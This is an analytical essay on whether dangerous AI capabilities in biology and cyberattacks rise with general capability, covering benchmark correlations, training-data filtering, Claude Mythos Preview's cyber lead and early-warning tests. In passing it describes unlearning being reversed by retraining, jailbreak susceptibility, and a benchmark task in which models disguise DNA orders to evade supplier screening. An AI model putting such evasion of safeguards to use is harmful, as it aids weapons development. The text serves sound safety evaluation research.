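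Training on a broader range of tasks seems to improve performance on a wider range of other tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on many automatically generated environments. The average gain was as large on unfamiliar optimisation problems as on new examples of the kinds it had practised. The gain was less than half as large when the structure of the decisions changed or the model had less freedom to investigate. The model also improved on outside tests, including travel planning, where the quality of its plans rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

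Together, these experiments favour a mixture of the two worlds. General training helps a lot in subjects that pre-training covered well, while unfamiliar tasks and environments mostly need specific training. Most of the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer and came from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen. Cheng and colleagues note that some surprising effects, such as maths gains from random rewards, are much weaker in other families. Frontier models also train on far more domains than any of these experiments included, so fewer tasks may be unfamiliar to them.

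### Correlations that come from the tests

Some agreement between benchmarks has little to do with ability. Test-like material gets into training data easily because public datasets contain material copied from one another. When Cheng and colleagues combined three collections of maths problems, they removed 27% of the problems because the same text also appeared inside another problem. Many such collections include questions from past competitions, so a developer that trains on them may raise its model's scores on several maths benchmarks at once, including ones it never meant to target. Including two benchmarks that draw on the same competitions also counts one skill twice, which makes the general factor look larger.

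Multiple-choice tests share another weakness in that their options can give away the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge related to weapons, while guessing would score 25%. A model that gets better at spotting such cues could improve on tests of biology, law and physics without learning anything about those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version that left out the questions three other models could answer from the options alone.

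Learning how to present an answer can have the same effect. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the original model scored 11% on a planning test, and every maths-trained version scored at least 65%. The original model had never been trained to answer questions in a set format, so some of the rise may reflect better formatting instead of better planning. Contamination and answer cues are less plausible explanations when a benchmark uses new problems and tests the work directly, for instance by running a program the model wrote.

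### Taking one capability out

The second intervention is to remove a subject from the training data. If capabilities depended only on general ability, this should make little difference, because general ability would make up for the loss. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, including one on the full data. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list they had drawn from papers related to biological threats. This removed 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage.

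The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. But on a version of WMDP-Bio that didn't show them the answer options, they performed no better than chance. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, the models resisted relearning the material far better than models with safeguards added after training.

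So a model can have ordinary general ability and almost no knowledge of one dangerous subject. But filtering removed knowledge more than skill. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool might therefore restore much of what filtering removed, at least where the information is public. The unfiltered model was also weak, scoring only about 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, and the test covers facts rather than laboratory work.

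Rathi and Radford went further by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Because such small models have no measurable dangerous capabilities, they removed medicine as a stand-in. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The largest token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not change. The effect also grew with model size, whereas one would expect it to shrink if general ability filled the gap.

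Neither study shows that every danger can be removed this way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking skill may be harder to separate than knowledge of pathogens because it depends heavily on ordinary programming.

Unlearning attempts the same separation after pre-training, by training a finished model to lose a capability. It can produce equally low scores, but they are less reliable. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, initially worked about as well as filtering, but further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering took 13 times as much retraining to reverse as RMU, another unlearning method. An unlearned model's low score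 may therefore show only that the capability is hard to reach, so evaluators have reason to doubt a score that is low for a model of that general ability.

Specialised biological models separate capabilities because they have great skill in one field and little or none outside it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews systems such as Evo 2, which learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA instead of ordinary text. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those genomes worked in the laboratory. Benchmarks of coding and general knowledge can't measure a model like this, so a low or missing general score is not evidence that it is safe.

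Evo 2's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but another group later trained it on 110 of them, which gave it a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. General models can also use specialised software. ChemCrow, for example, combined GPT-4 with chemistry tools and a robotic laboratory to plan and carry out syntheses. A general model's test scores may therefore understate what it can do with such software.

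### What each cause implies for evaluators

To the extent that capabilities share an underlying cause, general tests provide evidence about dangers nobody has tested for. An unusually large training run would be a reason to check every domain, and a high score on a broad index would be evidence of dangerous capability even in a field with no good test of its own. Shared component skills support a narrower inference. They make it useful to measure the steps specific to a dangerous task, because a model that already has the shared skills may improve abruptly at the task when it acquires the last missing skill.

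Transfer makes the contents of the pre-training data important. If a developer has thoroughly filtered out a subject, general progress should reveal less about the model's knowledge of it, though the model may still be able to use what it finds by searching. If the material was left in, training for something else could make the model better at using it. And if much of the correlation comes from familiar questions and answer formats, a rise on public benchmarks may not be a warning of anything, so evaluators need some tests that developers have not seen.

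In a more contingent world, evaluators would learn more from a developer's training priorities than from another general benchmark. They would want to know which skills it is buying data for, which reinforcement learning environments it has built, and what its customers want. Epoch AI expects capabilities in such a world to keep improving broadly only while developers can afford to train for all of them. A change in priorities could break a correlation that had held for years. If a developer bought a large set of hacking exercises, its next model could improve sharply at cyberattacks while its general score barely moved.

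## Whether dangerous capabilities follow general capability

The filtering experiments show that a developer can separate a dangerous capability from general capability. To find out whether the two rise together when nobody tries to separate them, researchers need many models' scores on dangerous tasks and a measure of each model's general capability. They have this data for hazardous knowledge and, with more gaps, for practical skill in biology and hacking.

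### Hazardous knowledge in 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety mostly measure capability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variance, to give each model a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

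One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions on their filtered models. Ren and colleagues inverted WMDP scores so that a higher number meant a safer model, as on their other safety benchmarks. In their results, a negative correlation between WMDP score and general capability therefore means that more capable models tend to have more hazardous knowledge.

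| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Chemistry | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.86 | −0.86 |

These correlations look stronger than the average of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. But a combined score contains less noise than a single test, so any benchmark should correlate better with the combination. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, a further test of the same kind should correlate with their average at

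r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With twelve tests and r = 0.675, this comes to approximately 0.81, because the calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. Hazardous knowledge in all three subjects therefore followed general capability at least as closely as one more ordinary benchmark would have.

The models ranged from a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and this wide range raises the correlation. If the spread in capability were half as wide, the biology correlation would fall from 0.88 to about 0.67, according to the range-restriction formula. WMDP also shares its multiple-choice format with several of the twelve ordinary benchmarks, so the answer cues that O'Brien and colleagues found could have raised scores on both. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, add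 that many WMDP questions resemble science quiz questions, and that the best models were already close to the maximum score by mid-2025, so the test can no longer separate leading models.

Ren and colleagues also tested how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. Resistance had a weak negative correlation with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43 depending on the type of attack. The more capable models knew more dangerous facts and were, if anything, slightly easier to trick into revealing them. The result comes from open models from 2024, but it is a reason not to assume that safeguards improve as capabilities do.

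### Practical skill in biology

Most of the recent biology scores come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for several leading companies. Its public dashboard covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio combines the results in a Bio Capabilities Index, using Epoch AI's method for the ECI. Comparing the two indices should be straightforward, but nobody appears to have published a correlation between them. The correlation would probably be high simply because both indices rise over time. The residuals would be more informative, because they would show whether models with the same ECI, released within a few months of each other, differ much in biology.

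For now, the best evidence comes from scores on individual tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, many of which require practical knowledge that is hard to find online. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an online post about the test's release in 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. A year later, SecureBio (2026) measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model.

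A gain of ten points in a little over a year does not show that virology lags behind general capability, even though it seems small for a period of rapid general progress. Scores on the test may rise slowly as general capability improves, as they do on WeirdML. GPT-5.6 Sol also set records on two of SecureBio's three other knowledge tests and outscored every human expert on all four, which fits a shared trend.

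The ranking of individual models is less regular. World-Class Bio has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. GPT-5.5's pre-release version scored 53% on it, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 57% and GPT-5.2 Pro 63% on the questions they did not refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 68%. A developer that skipped this test for GPT-5.4 because it was more capable in general than GPT-5.2 Pro would have overestimated its score. That error is on the safe side, but the same irregularity could as easily lead a developer to underestimate a model.

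Different biology tests can also favour different companies' models. The biology software company LatchBio ran 22 combinations of models and agent software on its own biosecurity benchmark. Scores ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 50% for Claude Opus 5. The top three combinations all used Anthropic models and the bottom six all used OpenAI models, although OpenAI's Sol had done well on SecureBio's tests. The results do not contradict each other, because Sol and Luna are different models and the two organisations test different skills. They suggest that company-specific strengths, like the "Claudiness" Epoch AI found in general benchmarks, extend to biology.

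#### How refusals distort the comparison

Many models refuse to answer dangerous questions, which makes any correlation between dangerous capabilities and general capability hard to measure. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses often will score low even if it knows the answers. If they exclude refusals, they compare models on different sets of questions, and the few questions that a frequently refusing model does answer may be easier. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on especially dangerous human pathogens. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest, but this is weak evidence that it knew more.

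The problem is worst for the most dangerous tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested eight models as agents on three tasks:

- designing DNA fragments that a laboratory can order and join together
- programming a laboratory robot to join them
- disguising a DNA sequence so that it gets past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders

On the screening task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. If refusals are counted as failures, the older model appears more dangerous than the newer ones, and the correlation with general capability could even have the wrong sign. SecureBio avoided this problem when it tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. That version set a record on a similar screening task, which the version meant for release refused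 to attempt. Outsiders without access to such versions cannot calculate a reliable correlation for current models.

Liu and colleagues also found that scores differed between skills within biology. Some models scored perfectly on the fragment and robot tasks, which rely on published methods. Scores were lowest on the screening task, for which no protocol exists, and Liu and colleagues infer that models are better at applying established methods than at inventing new ones. Refusals weaken this inference, because three of the strongest models have no scores on the screening task and Claude Opus 4 has very few. The models that attempted the screening task still did better than the median human expert, who had up to five hours for each task.

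### Skill at cyberattacks

Cyber skill is easier to test than biology because evaluators can give a model a real network to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' challenges. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

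AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22, or 38% more. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Progress therefore looks gradual if evaluators count steps but abrupt if they count completed attacks.

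Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a version of the ECI's method to combine results from about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's, into a Cyber-ECI. The best models' scores on this index have followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. As with biology, Epoch AI gives no correlation between this index and the general one. Such a correlation would also need careful interpretation, because some of the cyber tests measure ordinary computing skills. In one, a model only has to turn plain English into computer commands.

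Cyberattacks require at least two skills that need not improve together. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Most benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, but the evidence on whether it was better at finding weaknesses is more mixed.

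Twenty-one organisations using Mythos Preview to check their software reported 142% more serious weaknesses in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. One security company claims that even small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in judging which ones were real and serious.

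### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because of its cyber skills. The model is a useful test of whether a dangerous capability can advance faster than general capability, because there are estimates of how far ahead of trend it was both in cyber skills and overall. Researchers disagree about the overall estimate and about what caused the jump in cyber skills.

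#### How far ahead it was in cyber

On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview scored as high as the trend predicted for a model released about seven months later. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was probably ahead of the trend, but how far ahead is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI attributes this claim partly to confusion between versions. Several organisations had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed much like GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April was considerably stronger. The older tests had also become too easy to show a difference between the models. In the system card published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model solved each of 35 challenges from the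 Cybench benchmark on all ten attempts. The gap became visible only when researchers released harder tests of exploit writing. Scores near a test's maximum can therefore hide a residual just as it becomes large.

#### How far ahead it was in general

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued that the general alarm was excessive. He was responding to METR's latest time-horizon graph, on which an early version of Mythos Preview stood out. In a post on X, Marcus credited the writer Ramez Naam with the observation that the model was not off trend on the ECI, which Marcus called a broader measure. If he is right, general capability explains almost none of the seven-month lead in cyber, and a developer tracking only general capability would have missed it.

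Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models' general capability has recently improved faster than before. For the system card, the company built a version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted its best models' scores over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which of three earlier models the company used as the dividing point. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a jump in general capability, with at least half a year of normal progress in two months.

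Small measurement errors can greatly change a slope calculated over such a short period. Suppose a company's index normally rises 12 points a year, and a new model released two months after the last one gains 5 points. That is 30 points a year, or 2.5 times the usual rate. If the measured gain is off by up to 2 points in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. Anthropic says the error bars on the model's score are quite large because few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this capable. It also says another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the jump look larger or smaller.

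Marcus and Anthropic could both be right, because they compare the model with different trends. The public ECI includes models from every company, while Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models. If a company's models have been slightly below the industry's trend, a sudden jump may only bring it level with that trend. The two indices also use mostly different benchmarks. If Anthropic's internal tests include more coding and agent tasks than the public ones, a model that is especially good at those tasks will get a higher score from Anthropic than from Epoch AI.

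Whether general capability explains much of Mythos Preview's cyber lead depends on which estimate of its general capability is better. On the LessWrong reading, the model was at least four months ahead in general, which leaves no more than about three of the seven months to explain. Subtracting four months from Epoch AI's interval gives a range from one month behind to nine months ahead, which is consistent with no special jump in cyber. On Marcus's reading, there is nothing to subtract, and the interval excludes zero. The subtraction is only a rough guide because Epoch AI's trend and Anthropic's use different data. Still, Mythos Preview is so far a less clear case of a dangerous capability outpacing general progress than the cyber figures alone suggest.

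#### Where the skill came from

Two accounts of Claude Mythos Preview describe its cyber skills as a by-product of general improvement. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. *How scary is Claude Mythos* (2026) is more cautious. It says that Anthropic mostly made the model smarter and better at coding, and that the dangerous skills followed somewhat incidentally, so the training could still have included some security exercises.

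AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly and heavily on cyberattacks, though he stresses that he has no inside information. His main evidence is that the gains were largest in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In his experience, a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted training. Cyberattacks also suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic had already built cyber tests for its safety evaluations, and he thinks it could have turned them into training exercises with little trouble.

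Either a general improvement or one newly acquired skill could explain the pattern of gains, because an exploit requires a long chain of steps and either change could have raised the success rate sharply. Cyber skill also depends on coding, where Mythos Preview had improved a lot. Anthropic's statement is about what the company set out to train. It does not establish how much the model learned about attacks from ordinary coding exercises, some of which involve finding and fixing the kinds of bugs that attackers exploit. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers but has not published the details, so outsiders can't check whether those advances were general.

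To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of the model without any security exercises, or without the bug-fixing exercises, and measure how much cyber skill it lost. Nobody outside the company can do that. But outsiders can test one of Millidge's predictions, that open models with similar training could reach similar cyber skill within about a year. If an open model with mediocre general scores matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, that would show that targeted training is enough to produce the skill, though not that Anthropic had used such training.

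Mythos 5, the next model in the family, made a smaller advance in cyber. The security company Irregular tested the models on complete attacks, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its biology skills had also become a concern. Anthropic (2026) released the same underlying model in two forms, and the one for general use, Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in both fields. Whatever caused the jump in Mythos Preview, a single model now had dangerous skills in both biology and cyber.

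### From test scores to harm

The evidence so far is about test scores, which may follow general capability more closely than actual harm does. Ho and Berg argue that biology tests are more informative when models do badly. A model that fails them probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out many of the difficulties of real work. A person making a pathogen needs manual skill that comes only with practice, and equipment and materials that are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention.

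They do not think these obstacles are decisive. Many people already have access to laboratories, and virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles. Ho and Berg therefore thought that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, even though the tests had not shown that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

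Trials with human participants address the gap more directly. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that novices with AI assistance did 4.16 times as well on computer-based biology tasks. The laboratory trial that Musheno cites, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, found no similar improvement. Among its 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

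With two groups of about equal size, those percentages correspond to four people finishing with AI and five without. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect of AI. Even if ten people with AI had finished, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant. The result is still good evidence that the AI models did not make the whole sequence easy for novices. The trial used mid-2025 models, which were well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's tests.

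Ho and Berg warned that laboratory trials may overstate how much AI would help a real attacker, because participants are given a working laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find one. Trials may also understate the help, since participants have less time and probably less determination than an attacker.

The gap between what a model can do on a computer and what it can achieve in a laboratory can be much smaller when a machine does the manual work. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot, with a person passing error messages back to the model. All three of their experiments assembled the intended DNA correctly. This was a routine procedure with a commercial kit, far from making a pathogen, but it suggests that novices are held back partly by a lack of manual skill rather than a lack of instructions.

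Cyber tests can also be easier than real attacks. AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly protected company networks once it has access to them, but says it cannot tell whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

None of these studies measures how harm changes with general capability. A trial that compares AI users with internet users measures uplift at only one level of capability, but finding a correlation requires several levels. Researchers would have to give models of different ability to comparable groups of novices and see whether those with the more capable models got further in the laboratory. Because only about 6% of people complete the sequence, each group would need several hundred participants, unless the researchers measured progress on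 individual steps instead.

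## What correlated tests can and cannot warn of

Trials of that size are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers rely on cheaper proxy tests for early warning. A proxy test can provide it if models pass the test at a lower level of ability than the dangerous task requires. The warning's reliability depends on how strongly test scores correlate with ability at the task. Adding more tests may help less than a developer expects, because the same fault can distort all of them.

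### From index points to months

Imagine that a proxy test and a dangerous task both have a place on the ECI scale. Models pass the test at an ability of P and can do the dangerous task at an ability of T. If the best models gain g points a year, then

lead time = (T − P) / g

Epoch AI puts recent progress at about 15 points a year, so a gap of six points amounts to roughly five months. The six points are only illustrative, since developers mostly define thresholds by what a model can do, not by its score on a general index.

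Gaps between tests use up some of this time. A developer that tests every three months might not notice that its models have passed the proxy until three months later, which would leave two months to prepare.

The formula also assumes that the dangerous skill rises in step with the index. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber, which equals 8.75 points at 15 points a year. If a developer waits for the general index to reach P, a model with that lead in cyber is already 2.75 points beyond T. The warning then comes about two months after the crossing instead of five months before it. A cyber proxy would avoid this mistake if the extra skill built up over several models. If it all arrived in one release, the model would pass the proxy and the threshold at the same time.

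Some proxies also place a model on the scale more precisely than others. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Near the middle of the ECI's logistic curve, a score rises by α/4 for each index point, where α is the test's slope. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so its score rises about 5 percentage points per index point, and the standard error equals one index point, or less than a month of progress. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so the same error equals 2.5 index points, or two of the five months.

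### How much error a proxy leaves

A correlation of 0.73, Epoch AI's median for pairs of benchmarks, sounds high enough for one test to stand in for another. But if r is the correlation between a proxy and a target, the spread that remains in the target after a prediction from the proxy is

√(1 − r²)

as a fraction of the original standard deviation. For r = 0.73 this is √0.467, or 68%. If scores on a biology test have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions of those scores from a maths test will still have a typical error of about 7 points. To halve the original spread, the correlation would have to be 0.87.

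If a model has an average maths score, the chance that its biology score is more than one standard deviation above average is about 7%, assuming a normal distribution. Without the maths score, the chance would be 16%. The maths result is useful evidence, but a developer worried about a catastrophe would still want to run the biology test.

Adding general benchmarks reduces the error only up to a point. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.73, the average of ten general benchmarks predicts biology scores with an error 54% as large as their spread, and adding more benchmarks cannot reduce this below 52%. Most of the remaining error comes from how much better or worse the model is at biology than its general ability predicts, which only biology tests can measure.

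Residuals also determine how wide the gap between a general warning level and a threshold needs to be. Suppose models' biology ability varies around the level their general ability predicts, with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points. With a gap of six points, about 12% of models that had only just reached the warning level would already be past the capability threshold. To reduce this to 1%, the developer would need a gap of 11.6 points, or about nine months of progress, and would then get many more warnings about models far below the threshold.

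### Forecasting from a general score

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, turned the correlation between benchmarks into a forecasting method. Researchers had previously predicted performance from training compute, which works well within one family of models but poorly across families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. They ran a principal component analysis on eight benchmarks and 77 open models, and found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. To predict a new task, they fitted a logistic curve to the three component scores:

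expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's component scores, and a and the b values come from models that have already attempted the task.

They fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on tasks such as unscrambling words, which other researchers had called emergent because the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They also published predictions for future models and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, again with good results. On two benchmarks for agents, the curve, which weighted programming ability heavily, predicted GPT-4's score from models that scored more than ten points lower.

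That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the only strong models held out were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The method also works only if some models do at least slightly better than chance on the task. If every model so far has failed completely at a dangerous task, evaluators have no curve to fit and must use an easier proxy instead.

Forecasts based on compute can become outdated as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best scores that models achieve for a given amount of pre-training compute. For most tasks these scores were stable over time, but in maths reasoning they kept rising. If a dangerous skill behaved like maths, models would reach it with less and less compute, so a fixed compute threshold would give less warning over time.

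A warning system also needs to estimate when a capability will arrive. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did this by predicting a general score from a model's release date, then an agent benchmark score from the general score. It forecast the best scores for January 2026, with separate figures for low elicitation (simple prompts and tools) and high elicitation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the actual scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

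| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Survey median | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The actual scores are the best reported, so the high-elicitation forecasts are the fairer comparison. Those forecasts were 6 points too high for software engineering and 16 points too low for cyber. If general capability had simply risen faster than expected, both forecasts would have been too low. At least part of the cyber error must therefore be specific to Cybench or to cyber skill. The RE-Bench comparison is weak evidence, because the forecast assumed low elicitation and the actual score covers only five of the seven problems.

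The survey's errors had the same pattern, with forecasts 7 points too high for software and 20 points too low for cyber. Based on the respondents' comments, Epoch AI suspects that many did not extrapolate the trend on Cybench, and that they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

People can also forecast benchmark scores well and still misjudge a threshold. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks respondents gave this a low chance mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

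A developer can check how well a general score predicts performance by hiding one benchmark's results and predicting them from the other benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) sets out such a procedure for twelve economic benchmarks and 96 models. Its simplest predictor uses only release timing and model scale. The others use the average of the other scores, a single general factor, three factors, or three factors plus other facts about the models. The comparison with release timing would be especially useful for dangerous capabilities. If a general factor predicted biology scores no better than release dates did, the correlation would reflect little more than a shared trend, and a new model's high general score would be weak evidence of its biology skill.

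### Looking for missing components and sudden jumps

Evaluators can look for the skills that a dangerous capability requires instead of predicting the capability from general ability. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these skills precursory capabilities, or "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the dangerous action. It proposes arranging them in zones from basic to most dangerous, with each new skill bringing a model closer to a point that developers have agreed not to cross. Developers would report a precursory capability to government AI safety institutes as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model. They could also attach a safeguard to each zone instead of waiting for the final threshold.

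If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, a model's lack of that skill is stronger evidence of safety than a low general score. Once a model has the skill, evaluators know only that one obstacle is gone. To estimate the lead time, they still have to judge how soon models will gain the remaining skills.

Correlation affects how many separate warnings the zones provide. If three precursory skills and the final capability were spaced six ECI points apart, models improving steadily would move from one to the next in about five months. A model that gained 13 points in one release would acquire at least two of them at once. The developer could still use the zones to see how far the model had come, but would have missed the chance to respond in between.

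Experts can also be wrong about which skills are necessary. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats but could still help with a weapon in ways nobody tested. Someone could also combine two models that would each fail at least one test alone, using one for ideas and the other for practical details.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a broader kind of monitoring based on leading indicators, which are quick tests that developers run during training to spot a jump in capability. One is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Developers can measure it on scientific writing before a model is ready to answer questions. They compare the results with those of earlier models and investigate if the new model departs from the usual pattern in either direction.

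Such indicators are better at detecting a change than at showing how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers can't yet reliably predict what a benchmark gain means for real-world capability. It considers such predictions reasonable when a model is far from a threshold, because the model would still be below it even if the prediction were far off. Close to a threshold, a small gain may matter a lot. Many developers therefore run full tests after a fixed gain or time interval, no matter how far away the threshold seems. New abilities such as using a computer may also require separate tests, because a model can gain them without scoring higher on older benchmarks.

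When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it compared the model's time horizon with the trend. It had already judged that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate independently. Its estimate for the new model, 162 minutes, was on trend, and it concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement. But the plausible range was 75 to 350 minutes, more than two doublings, so a model well ahead of the trend could have produced the same estimate.

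### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

A test may also miss an ability that an AI system has. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how such misses delay the discovery that a system has crossed a threshold. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that the tests can be ordered along it by the level of danger they detect.

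A system's true level is y. Tests for levels above y always fail, so there are no false alarms, while tests for levels at or below y sometimes detect the ability and sometimes miss it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects it. This estimate can be too low but never too high. The sensitivity of the tests at each level is a rate, r, which is higher where the tests are more numerous or more reliable. (This r is not a correlation.) If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing of a threshold y* is

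e^(−k(y − y*))

The chance is 1 when the system reaches the threshold and falls as the system moves further past it. If the sensitivity varies, k(y − y*) becomes the area under the curve of r between y* and y.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (k = 2 and k = 0.5). Danger rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is at 5. Evaluators discover the crossing after half a step on average with the more sensitive tests, and after one and a half steps with the less sensitive ones. Their estimate of the danger settles at about 1/k below the true level, which is half a unit for the more sensitive tests and two units for the less sensitive ones. Even the less sensitive tests have only an 8% chance of missing the crossing by the time the system reaches level 10.

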